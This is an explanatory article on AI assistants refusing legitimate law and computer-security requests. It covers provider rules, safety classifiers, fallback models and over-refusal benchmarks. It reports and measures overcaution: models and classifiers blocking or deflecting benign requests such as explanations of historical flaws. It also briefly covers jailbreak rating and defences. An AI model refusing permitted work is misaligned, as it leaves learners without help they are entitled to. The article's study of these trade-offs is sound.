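# AI refusals and legitimate learning about law and computer security

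## Refusals, over-refusals and the requests at issue

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, within limits set by their makers. A refusal is a response that declines a request, whether it comes from the model itself or from a separate filter. Many refusals are uncontroversial, since few people want an assistant to help a stranger steal passwords. Law and computer security produce harder cases, because people in both fields learn rules and defences partly by studying how others get round them. A law student might ask how much of a song a film-maker may copy without a licence. A programmer might ask how attackers break into databases so that she can protect her own. The programmer's question is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer could help an attacker as well as a defender or student. The term describes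 how the answer could be used, not who is asking or whether the assistant should reply.

An over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the provider's own rules, or a reasonable reading of them, would allow. The provider is the company that trains and runs the model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a study of what happens inside models when they refuse, instead defines over-refusal as the refusal of a benign task, however sensitive the text involved. By that definition, a model that refuses to translate a hateful leaflet has over-refused, regardless of its provider's rules on hateful text.

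### The layers of restriction

A request can fail because of the provider's usage policy, the model's training, the product developer's system prompt, a safety classifier, or the account's access level.

The usage policy sets out what customers may do with the service, and a provider enforces it by warning or suspending those who break it. Even customers whom the provider has vetted must follow it. For example, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a trusted-access programme, which relaxes security restrictions for users after checks on their identity and work, but those users must still follow the ordinary policy.

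Providers change what a model writes through training, not through their terms for customers. They train the model on sample replies and on rankings of alternative replies until it tends to decline certain requests. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it intends in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in service "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a remark that KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) highlighted for German readers. A refusal may therefore contradict the published rules, and the rules do not show how often that happens.

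Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a homework tutor or a law firm's intake form. The business behind the product, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Under OpenAI's scheme, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged. If a tutoring company instructs the model never to write a finished essay, a pupil who asks for one is refused because of the company's choice rather than OpenAI's.

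A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks prompts and outputs and can stop the main model from answering. A false positive occurs when the classifier flags a harmless request as harmful. This doesn't always lead to an over-refusal, because the provider may pass the request to another model that answers it well. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its recent models, and they check files, search results and stored memories as well as the typed message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A student who uploads a chapter on malware could therefore trigger a classifier even with a bland question about the text.

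This layer can account for a large share of what users experience as the model's caution. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to six models and used the returned technical codes to identify what had stopped each blocked prompt. On Anthropic's Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts, 517 of which the test makers had labelled benign, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Two smaller models in the trial, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had no classifier stops, so the balance between classifier stops and model refusals differs greatly from model to model.

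Whether a model answers a request can also depend on the user's account. Anthropic lets all users review code for security, model threats and look for flaws in their own source code, but its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or the validation of exploits. Security professionals whose work this disrupts can apply for verification, though individuals can get only one of the programme's three tiers and need a paid plan. Under Daybreak, OpenAI's system of access tiers for security work, approval is not enough for users of its coding tool Codex, who must also work in the approved workspace with a supported client and the right control switched on.

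Users cannot easily tell which layer produced a refusal. In *Silenced by Design*, an essay on refusal as a form of censorship, El Touny (2026) recounts asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two published pieces on the military use of AI in Gaza. Copilot at first cited only blocked content, without specifying who had blocked it or why, and gave a reason only after further prompting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. El Touny suspects that the developer imposed a block. That is plausible, but training or a classifier could have produced much the same experience, and the wording of the first refusal did not show which was responsible.

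### The grades of blocking

In a hard refusal, the assistant openly declines or an error message appears instead of an answer. The learner loses time and perhaps some patience. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Still, the learner knows that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

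A soft refusal deflects a request or leaves out the useful part without openly declining. For example, a student who asks why a piece of code is vulnerable might receive three paragraphs on strong passwords. Beginners are the least able to notice what is missing, so they may think their question has been answered. The tone of a reply is also an unreliable guide, since a model may announce a refusal and then do the task, or promise to help and not do it. Li and colleagues therefore grade replies by whether they deliver all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none. They also distinguish alternatives that the model only offers from those it carries out. If a model explains the defence against an attack, the learner may need nothing more, whereas an offer to explain it requires another exchange.

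Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic's classifiers flag an offensive security request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over, with a visible notice, and handles the conversation until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. The older model may answer a textbook question just as well, but it falls further behind as the work gets harder. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that users of the stronger Fable 5 should expect high fallback rates on security tasks. The older model also has its own safeguards, and if those stop the request too, the learner gets a hard refusal.

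An account flag can affect more than the requests that caused it. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explains on a help page that a high volume of apparently risky security or biology requests can lead to extra checks on everything the account sends. A student who spends a week on security exercises might then get slower responses when working on a history essay. OpenAI adds that a notice does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, and that the checks end with time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a more severe measure, temporary loss of access, for the models it rates most capable in cybersecurity. A whole organisation can lose access if it has not given each of its users a separate identifier.

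Being flagged may also make people wary of asking. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the user sergeykomlev describes receiving a "Cyber Abuse" warning about a day after Codex helped write a data-export feature, an ordinary task, for the developer's own product. The developer's appeal failed, and the reply did not identify the prompt or the rule involved. This is one person's account, which outsiders cannot check, but if it is accurate, the developer had no way to learn from the warning.

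### Explaining, applying, producing and acting

Whether a block is a mistake depends on what the person wanted, which the topic alone does not show. They may want a general explanation of a rule or technique, or they may want the rule applied to their own case. They may also want the assistant to produce something usable, such as a document, a program or a passage of copied text, or to help them act on a system or work that belongs to someone else.

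One example is fair use, the doctrine in American law that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. An assistant explains it by setting out the factors that courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. A teacher who asks whether she may hand thirty pupils a chapter of a recent novel is asking the assistant to apply the doctrine. If the assistant then assembles the handout, including passages from the novel, it has produced the artefact. A request for the entire novel is a request to act on someone else's work. In copyright the last two steps overlap, because an assistant that prints the text has already made the copy.

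SQL injection is an attack on websites that build database commands from text that visitors type into a form. An explanation covers how a carelessly written program treats a visitor's text as part of the command, and how programmers prevent this by passing the text to the database separately. Applying that knowledge means looking for the flaw in one's own code. The artefact is an exploit, an input or script that extracts data from a vulnerable database, which a student can try on a practice site deliberately left vulnerable. Running the exploit against a live site without the owner's consent is an attack. In this case the artefact and the act are still separate steps, though an AI agent with web access could take the second without further help from the user.

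Hardly anyone objects to explanations of law or computer security, which fill textbooks. In law, people disagree about applying a rule to somebody's dispute. This comes close to giving legal advice, and a confident wrong answer may lose that person a case, but many people who ask have no lawyer to turn to. In security, few people object to help with checking one's own code, but they disagree about exploits. A teacher can argue that students who have never made an attack work do not understand the defence, and defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The objection is that an exploit that works on a practice site may also work on a live one, and nothing in the request shows which target the student has in mind. A closer reading of the prompt cannot remove that uncertainty, so the dispute is about who should bear the risk.

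Acting on other people's property can also be legitimate. Penetration testers attack live systems under contract to the owners, and anyone may reproduce a novel whose copyright has expired. An assistant can often work out whether an old novel is in copyright, but it can seldom verify that a site's owner has agreed to an attack. Legitimate learning includes explanation, application to the learner's own material, and the production of artefacts for uses and systems to which the learner has a right. Acting on another's system or work without permission or other lawful grounds falls outside it.

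Models already respond very differently to requests to explain something and requests to produce it. Jordan gathered borderline prompts that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, selected those that asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and retested 265 of them as requests to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten prompts on all four tries. The test excluded plainly harmful prompts, and Jordan did not try rewordings that still asked for the original product, so milder phrasing may explain part of the effect. Still, the result suggests that learners who want an explanation face far fewer refusals than those who need a usable product such as instructions or code.

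There are also reasons other than security for drawing the line there. One respondent to a small survey by El Touny reported that Gemini would not complete a learner's assignment but offered to explain the task, improve the readability and suggest references. Many teachers would call that a good outcome, but a count of refusals would still include it.

### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate can depend more on the choice of requests than on the choice of model. In Jordan's trial, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, an established collection of safe prompts that look unsafe, and to 15.7% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. The makers of both considered their prompts harmless. Li and colleagues, by contrast, gave 16 models 200 prompts they had selected as harmful, and recorded full or partial compliance only 21% of the time. A high refusal rate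 on such prompts is a sign that the models behaved as their makers intended.

Providers' statements about their own traffic need the same care. Anthropic can say, without contradiction, that most requests to Opus 5 trigger no fallback and that security users of Fable 5 should expect many. If one request in a thousand concerns penetration testing and a classifier blocks half of those, the provider blocks only 0.05% of its traffic for that reason, but a student of penetration testing can expect about half of their questions on the subject to be blocked.

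The count of refusals also depends on the method. On OR-Bench-Hard, another collection of supposedly harmless prompts, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of prompts and its classifier stopped a further 17.4%, so a researcher who overlooks the classifier misses almost three quarters of the total. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, against 20.9% when a reply counted as a refusal only if two other AI models both classified it as one. The phrase search gave the higher figure because GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase and then answered. The same search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which sound more conversational, finding 7.0% against 11.5%. Fallback to an older model is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who call the model from their own software have to set it up, so a researcher testing that way may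 record a refusal where an ordinary user would have received the older model's answer.

Someone must also decide which requests deserved an answer. If a student asks for a working exploit for a practice site and the assistant declines, a security instructor may count the refusal as an over-refusal, while the provider may count it as correct. Providers accept some of these disagreements in advance. *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, describes the safeguards on Fable 5 as "deliberately conservative" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). A student may therefore see a block on a harmless question as an error even when the filter is working as its designers intended.

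## What the providers' written rules allow

The OpenAI and Anthropic texts that matter most to a learner apply to different layers. OpenAI's Model Spec covers how the model itself should behave on every subject, while Anthropic's detailed account of its security restrictions, from July 2026, covers the safety classifiers on a single model, Fable 5. A question can be acceptable under one kind of rule and not the other. Both texts are evidence of what the companies intend, not of how their systems behave, and Anthropic warns that it may change the classifiers as it sees how they work in use.

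### OpenAI's Model Spec

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026 and is the eighth since May 2024. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares its headings with those of the August edition. The October edition no longer has a chapter called "Stay in bounds". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) had presented that chapter as a complete account of the reasons its models should refuse. The nearest counterpart now is "Minimize harm", one of the five values that organise the document.

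OpenAI treats the first value, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. It means working out what a person is trying to achieve, not just obeying the literal words. Minimising harm means keeping within firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Honesty and transparency mean the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is unsure. Human agency, as Newsroom America summarises it, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care covers the circumstances of everyone affected, social and professional norms, and work that people can rely on.

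A student's question about how an attack works involves several of these values. Faithfulness and human agency favour a full explanation, while minimising harm requires considering what somebody else could do with the same answer. OpenAI offers the five values as a framework for such tensions, particularly between one person's interests and society's, but the framework does not settle individual cases. Mowshowitz observes that the values frequently conflict. He also judges the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the reorganisation has probably changed little about which of a learner's questions get answered.

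Whether a user can persuade the model to lift a restriction depends on the rule's level of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. Only OpenAI controls System rules, which can vary with the product or the user's age. A developer can change a Developer rule, and a user can set aside a User rule by asking explicitly. The model sets aside a Guideline when the context makes clear that it does not fit. OpenAI prefers to make as many rules as possible Guidelines, to avoid paternalism. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that most rules are adjustable defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. A student who mentions that she is revising for a security exam may therefore lead the model to set aside a Guideline, but not a Root rule.

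In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) described Root rules as mostly prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. Mowshowitz found that the 2026 text puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking applicable laws, a change he regrets. A test based on legality is awkward for security students because whether an act is legal often depends on permission, which the model can seldom verify.

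OpenAI also sets a few red lines, which its latest revision left unchanged. One bars the use of its models for critical and high-severity harms, including the creation of cyber weapons. OpenAI's example for that item is weapons of mass destruction, so the threshold seems to be far above a classroom exercise. Below that threshold, under the 2025 edition, the model was to follow instructions unless they fell into specific categories that called for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps as far as safety permits. Under this scheme, a refusal has to rest on a specific rule, even when the topic is alarming.

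### Information that somebody could misuse

OpenAI's clearest early example of a dual-use request appeared in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which showed the model declining to give tips to a would-be shoplifter but telling a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepted that the answer to the shopkeeper would also be useful to a thief, and treated any later misuse as a matter for its usage policies. The example suggests that possible misuse was not, by itself, a reason to withhold an answer from someone with an apparently good purpose. Its obvious weakness is that a thief can get the same answer by claiming to own a shop.

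The usage policies therefore provide some of the protection against misuse. If a model answers a security question in line with the Spec and the person uses the answer to break into something, OpenAI can still act against the account. So the model can be more generous than it could be if its reply were the only protection. However, OpenAI can act only after the misuse, and only if it notices the misuse and can connect it to the account.

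Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, from early 2025, discusses separate provisions on creators' rights, illicit behaviour and regulated advice, which includes legal advice. A rule on creators' rights protects the copyright owner, and a rule on regulated advice protects the person asking. Neither gives a reason to refuse a general explanation of the law.

The October 2026 edition adds guidance on unclear requests. According to Mowshowitz, the model should try to cover the plausible readings, ask for clarification where needed, or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning is a reason not to refuse requests on suspicion, but OpenAI wrote it mainly about models that overrule people for their own good, which is a different problem from a user hiding a wish to attack a third party.

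In one worked example, OpenAI treats a flat refusal as a mistake. A user who once asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. Ordering the cake would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give that request too much weight. OpenAI's preferred reply asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The example applies only partly to security, where a wrong guess can harm people other than the user and an attacker has strong reason to lie about his intentions.

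Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that in many of its new examples, more than one reason already settles the answer, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for learners, because a request for a working exploit with a plausible but unproven purpose is the kind of case where general values support both helping and refusing, and where a worked answer would help most.

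### What OpenAI promises to people who are learning

The new edition deals with learning more directly than with security. If a user has said she wants to learn a skill and then asks for something that would let her skip the practice, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose whether it does the task for her or works on it with her. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI adds that the model must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. So if a student learning to find software flaws asks for a finished solution, the model is meant to ask a short question, then give her the solution if she still wants it and no other rule forbids it. A model that keeps steering her back to the exercise after she has chosen the solution would be breaking the rule.

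Additional rules apply to users aged 13 to 17. Everything under "Minimize harm" applies to them, and the model should also involve a trusted adult in matters of safety. Because OpenAI can vary its System rules by age, a sixteen-year-old in a school security club may face restrictions that her teacher does not, even if they word their requests identically. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe further guidance for teenagers in the August revision, but it concerned their relationships with the assistant, not technical subjects.

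Businesses that build on OpenAI's models may add their own restrictions. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI gave developers broad latitude to do so, expecting that those who restricted users too tightly would lose customers to competitors. That is a reasonable expectation for adults who choose and pay for an app. Competition protects pupils much less, because the school chooses the tutoring product and they cannot switch to another.

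OpenAI also promises users of ChatGPT and its other direct products access to the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour. It keeps that promise mainly by publishing the Spec, which doesn't explain particular refusals. OpenAI describes the published version as fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, but that version leaves out some details, and the company can also supply System rules through more detailed policies or system messages that users may not see. The developer who received an unexplained "Cyber Abuse" warning could have read the whole Spec and still not known which of his prompts had caused it.

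### Anthropic's constitution and its four security categories

Anthropic's constitution describes in general terms how Claude should behave. Mowshowitz says OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened this difference. OpenAI defends its choice in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if its models obeyed or disobeyed instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

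Rules have a practical advantage for learners, because a student can point to one and argue that it does not cover her case. Character is harder to appeal to, but a model that understands why a restriction exists may handle unforeseen requests better. The two approaches also differ less than they seem to, since OpenAI called for good judgment in situations that instructions do not address when it announced the new Spec.

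Anthropic supplements the model's character with much more concrete rules for computer security. Its July 2026 account of Fable 5 sorts security requests into four categories and gives examples of each. These categories govern the classifiers, which work alongside the model's training, access controls and later monitoring.

| Category | Examples from Anthropic's list | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
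| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing, improving or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; bug bounties; developing exploits; gaining higher privileges on a system; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic has better controls for admitting known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
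| Benign use | Secure coding; log analysis; reverse engineering of malware; certifications and education; historical vulnerabilities; practices taught in schools or textbooks | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic says it prohibits some activities outright because they help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that this imbalance is weaker for some of them. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, for example, to check whether their alarms work. Anthropic blocks both anyway, arguing that they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. Some of the coursework for a class on testing antivirus software therefore falls into the same prohibited category as ransomware.

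High-risk activities, by contrast, are part of security professionals' ordinary work. According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation. Requests seldom include proof of either, so the classifiers block the activity as a whole. This is defensible given the missing information, but it means that a request's falling into this category is not evidence that it is improper.

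In the low-risk category, Anthropic accepts blocking many requests it does not find very worrying, as part of its safety margin. Someone learning to map which services a public server offers may have one request blocked and another answered, depending on how clearly safe the wording looks.

Work on vulnerabilities falls into three of the categories. Fixing a simple or already identified flaw is benign, finding one that other models or tools can find is low-risk, and finding one that only Fable 5 could find is high-risk. Anthropic allows much of this work because it accepts the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and responsibly disclose flaws. It does not allow automatic exploit generation, since attackers can build exploits from a public report or even from the patch that fixes the flaw.

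This arrangement lets the boundary move even if Anthropic never edits the list. Anthropic illustrates the idea in a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw then, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the result as serious. If a model found it today, the rating would fall to nothing, because every scanner detects it. If the same reasoning were applied to the classifiers, a high-risk search would become low-risk once rival models caught up. A student also cannot tell where her own request falls on the list unless she knows what those rivals can do.

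The benign category is the most encouraging for learners and the least precise. Its only entry on formal study is "Certifications and education". Yet some penetration testing certificates require candidates to break into practice machines, and Anthropic classes penetration testing as high-risk. Anthropic doesn't say which entry takes priority. The rules on malware overlap in a similar way, because reverse engineering it is benign but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst who has to repair a damaged sample before she can study it is doing something close to both. Even requests in the benign category aren't guaranteed an answer, since Anthropic warns on its verification page that malware analysis may be interrupted.

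Some of the ways young people first learn about computers, such as modifying games and automatically collecting data from websites, are outside the scope of Anthropic's security classifiers. Anthropic's list of out-of-scope activities also includes fraud and solving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some items on the list and that it does not consider others harmful, but it does not say which are which. A teenager who wants to modify a game cannot tell from the list whether a separate classifier will block the request.

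### Three sample requests

Suppose a student asks how Log4Shell worked. Anthropic's categories clearly allow an answer, because the question concerns a historical vulnerability whose explanation is now textbook material. Any block would probably be a false positive. OpenAI's principles also allow an answer, though less directly. The explanation strengthens the student's understanding, falls well short of a cyber weapon, and adds little to what an attacker can already find about a long-public flaw. Both companies therefore intend their systems to answer, and a refusal would be an over-refusal.

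The companies' written rules are harder to apply when the student asks for a working exploit for a practice machine, a computer that its makers left vulnerable on purpose. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, and its account does not mention practice machines. The student could argue that her request is educational, but Anthropic specifically says it blocks exploit generation, and the classifier cannot confirm where the exploit will run, so a block is more likely. That block would follow Anthropic's rules even though the request is legitimate.

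OpenAI's general principles settle the matter less firmly. Attacking a machine built for the purpose is lawful and the student's aim is to learn, which favours helping her, but the model cannot check her account of the target. The Spec's guidance on unclear requests would allow the model to ask about the exercise, or to explain the flaw and work through the student's own attempt. For professionals, OpenAI makes part of the decision outside the conversation. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes two Daybreak access tiers for approved defenders in explicitly authorised engagements. A first-year student with a practice machine has permission to attack it but is unlikely to have proof of such an engagement.

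Under the new Spec, an AI agent that runs the exploit as well as writing it should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. It needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would harm other people beyond what social norms accept. These rules do not forbid attacking the practice machine, which is the purpose of the exercise. But the agent must take care to keep the attack on that machine, because a student can easily mistype an address or accidentally connect her practice network to the internet.

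The third request is for an explanation of a copyright exception, such as fair use in the United States. Neither OpenAI's red lines nor Anthropic's four categories mention copyright, and the explanation copies nothing. OpenAI's emphasis on helping people to understand and choose for themselves supports a full answer. Anthropic's security classifiers don't cover the question, so Claude's response depends mainly on its training. The written rules give less guidance if the student describes her own film and asks whether she may use a thirty-second clip. The model then has to judge how far it can apply the law to her facts without presenting a guess as a lawyer's opinion.

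Some copyright questions also touch on security. American law generally forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, with exceptions that include one for certain security research. A student who asks what that exception covers is asking about law, and Anthropic lists policy and high-level descriptions of security activity as benign. If she then asks how researchers get past a particular lock, she comes close to the "authentication bypasses" in the high-risk category. Anthropic's list does not specify when her questions become a request for the bypass itself.

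## Tests with harmless prompts that look harmful

To measure over-refusal in a controlled test, researchers send a model prompts it should answer and count how many it declines. Everyday prompts are of little use for this because models seldom refuse them. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, two existing defences kept refusals below 1% on standard science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, the same defences raised refusals by about 8 and 16 percentage points.

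Someone has to write the prompts, confirm that they are harmless, and decide which replies count as refusals. Many test makers also include prompts that a model should refuse, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Safe questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Others ask what armed robbery is, how to steal a car in a video game, or what a fictional spy's password is. The researchers judged the safety of the prompts themselves, and chose questions so plainly safe that few readers would disagree. They then edited the questions slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, so that killing a process became killing a person. A model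 that refuses both versions is probably reacting to the word "kill", while one that answers both does well on the safe prompts because it lacks caution.

Both failures appeared in 2023. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of them but complied with nearly two thirds of the unsafe prompts. GPT-4 did well on both sets, except that it refused about half the questions about fictional characters' private details. Jordan's more recent figure of 0.4% for refusals written by Opus 5 suggests that XSTest can no longer tell the best models apart.

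Röttger and colleagues read every reply themselves, with two people grading each one. They counted a reply that only suggested alternatives as a full refusal, and one that refused and then answered as a partial refusal. Automatic methods ranked the models in much the same order but misclassified some replies. A search for stock phrases counted GPT-4's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal. GPT-4, used as a grader, classified 5.6% of Llama 2's replies to safe prompts as partial refusals, while the human graders classified 21.6% that way. The human grading could also miss soft refusals, such as a vague reply to a student's question, because it counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant.

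Counting refusals is even harder when an AI agent works through a task in many steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, searches for refusal phrases and checks for signals from the provider's content filter. On one of its two benchmarks, it counts a refusal only if the attempt fails. On the other, it counts a refusal even if the agent later gives the right answer, so the two refusal rates are not comparable.

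### Larger sets written by models

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work with Mixtral, a model with relatively few safety restrictions. Mixtral wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each one into five that sounded risky but should be safe. Three models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they voted against a prompt, the researchers had another model answer it and kept the prompt if the three models judged the answer harmless. They ended up with about 80,000 prompts.

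When checked against human labels, the panel was right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for a human expert. It passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe, but few prompts were harmful at that stage, and Cui and colleagues estimated that less than 2% of the prompts it approved were harmful. They tried Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because it was too conservative and agreed less often with the other models. A panel of stricter models would have labeled fewer prompts as safe, so OR-Bench would have counted fewer refusals as mistakes.

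A subset called OR-Bench-Hard contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models of 2024 had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of these, and the original GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Cui and colleagues warn that selecting prompts this way inflates refusal rates, and that the full collection better reflects normal use.

OR-Bench tested how often 32 models refused safe prompts and how often they refused 600 harmful ones. Cui and colleagues ranked the models on each measure and found a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical. Models that refused more harmful prompts therefore also tended to refuse more safe ones. The correlation doesn't show that every gain in safety must reduce usefulness. GPT-4 Turbo and the latest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo tested both refused 12.7% of the hard safe prompts, but the GPT-4 family was much better at refusing harmful ones.

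None of OR-Bench's ten categories covers computer security or law. Its "illegal" category concerns unlawful acts, not legal questions such as a tenant's about her rights. A few prompts come close, including one that asks for help accessing restricted data legally and with authorisation. But a real student would probably name the database and paste in the error message. Without such details, even a willing human expert would have to ask what the person meant.

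*FalseReject* (2025) argues that XSTest had become too easy for the strongest models, and offers a harder set of prompts. It also supplies good answers with the prompts, so that developers can train models to refuse less. But if a model was trained on the published prompts, or on close imitations of them, a low refusal rate on them may not carry over to questions it has never seen.

The scoring rules also differ. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts "safe partial compliance" as a success on FalseReject but counts partial refusals as errors on XSTest. A reply that explains the idea behind an attack but leaves out the code the student asked for could therefore raise a model's score on FalseReject and lower it on XSTest.

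### Tests on security and law

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced a false refusal rate for security, which is the share of borderline prompts that a model refuses. Borderline prompts may look malicious but are harmless and show no bad intent. Several models of the time refused less than 15% of them, while Code Llama 70B, a model built for programming, refused 70%. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts, credits *CyberSecEval 2* with formalising the trade-off between refusing malicious prompts and answering harmless ones, but does not itself cover false refusals.

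Meta's researchers acknowledged that many security requests can be read as harmless or malicious, such as requests for help with port scanning, which means checking which services a computer offers to the network. A tester who labelled such a request harmless would count a block as a false refusal, while Anthropic would consider the block part of its safety margin.

FORTRESS, a test set about national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has similar keywords. The harmless prompts help show whether a model is reacting to intent or to vocabulary. Its successor in English and Korean, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), contains 1,235 such pairs. Each pair has its own checklist, usually of about six yes-or-no items, for judging how much harm a reply would do, which is more exact than asking a grader for a single verdict. However, the subjects include chemical weapons,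 terrorism and illicit finance, which give a provider more reason for caution than a lesson on a well-known software flaw does.

The nearest equivalent for law is *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models with multiple-choice questions about lawful military conduct. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of them, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of military doctrine. These are all old models, and their answers about the use of weapons are little evidence of how they would handle questions about copyright or employment rights. Researchers have used separate collections of prompts to study requests for copyrighted text and requests for help getting around unjust rules.

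### CyberDualEval

Recent results for security alone come from Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*. They took 430 vulnerable programs, mostly with publicly recorded flaws, and gave each model three separate tasks for each program:

- find a flaw in the source code and explain it;
- write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as an input that crashes the program;
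- write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as running code on the target.

The researchers treated every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. For the proofs of concept, three security experts scored from 1 to 4 how far a correct answer would take an attacker towards a working attack, and the main analysis treats scores of 1 and 2 as safe. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. A test with two models supported the scores. When given a proof of concept with a score of 4, each model built a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 and 21 cases without it.

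Pairs of experts still gave the same request the same score only 52.5% of the time, and in about 18% of comparisons one expert rated it safe and the other rated it risky. If specialists with detailed instructions disagree this much, it is debatable whether some of the "harmless" requests that models refuse are harmless.

Five of the seven closed models, which are available only through a provider's service, refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, including all 157 requests for safer proofs of concept. GPT-6 Astra was the most accommodating of the five and refused only five requests for an explanation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the strictest, and its results imply that it refused about half of the requests for an explanation. Each of the three open-weight models refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests, which is convenient for students, but these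 models also attempted nearly all the exploits.

The closed models were poor at telling safer proofs of concept from riskier ones. Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answers to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. A crude rule that allows all explanations and blocks everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.724, and behaved almost exactly like that rule. The older Opus 4.8 did answer some proofs of concept, but it refused more of the safer ones (93.0%) than of the riskier ones (75.8%).

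Provider filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so a test of the models without them would have missed nearly all of those refusals. Every handover from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 counted as a refusal, whether or not Opus 5 would have answered.

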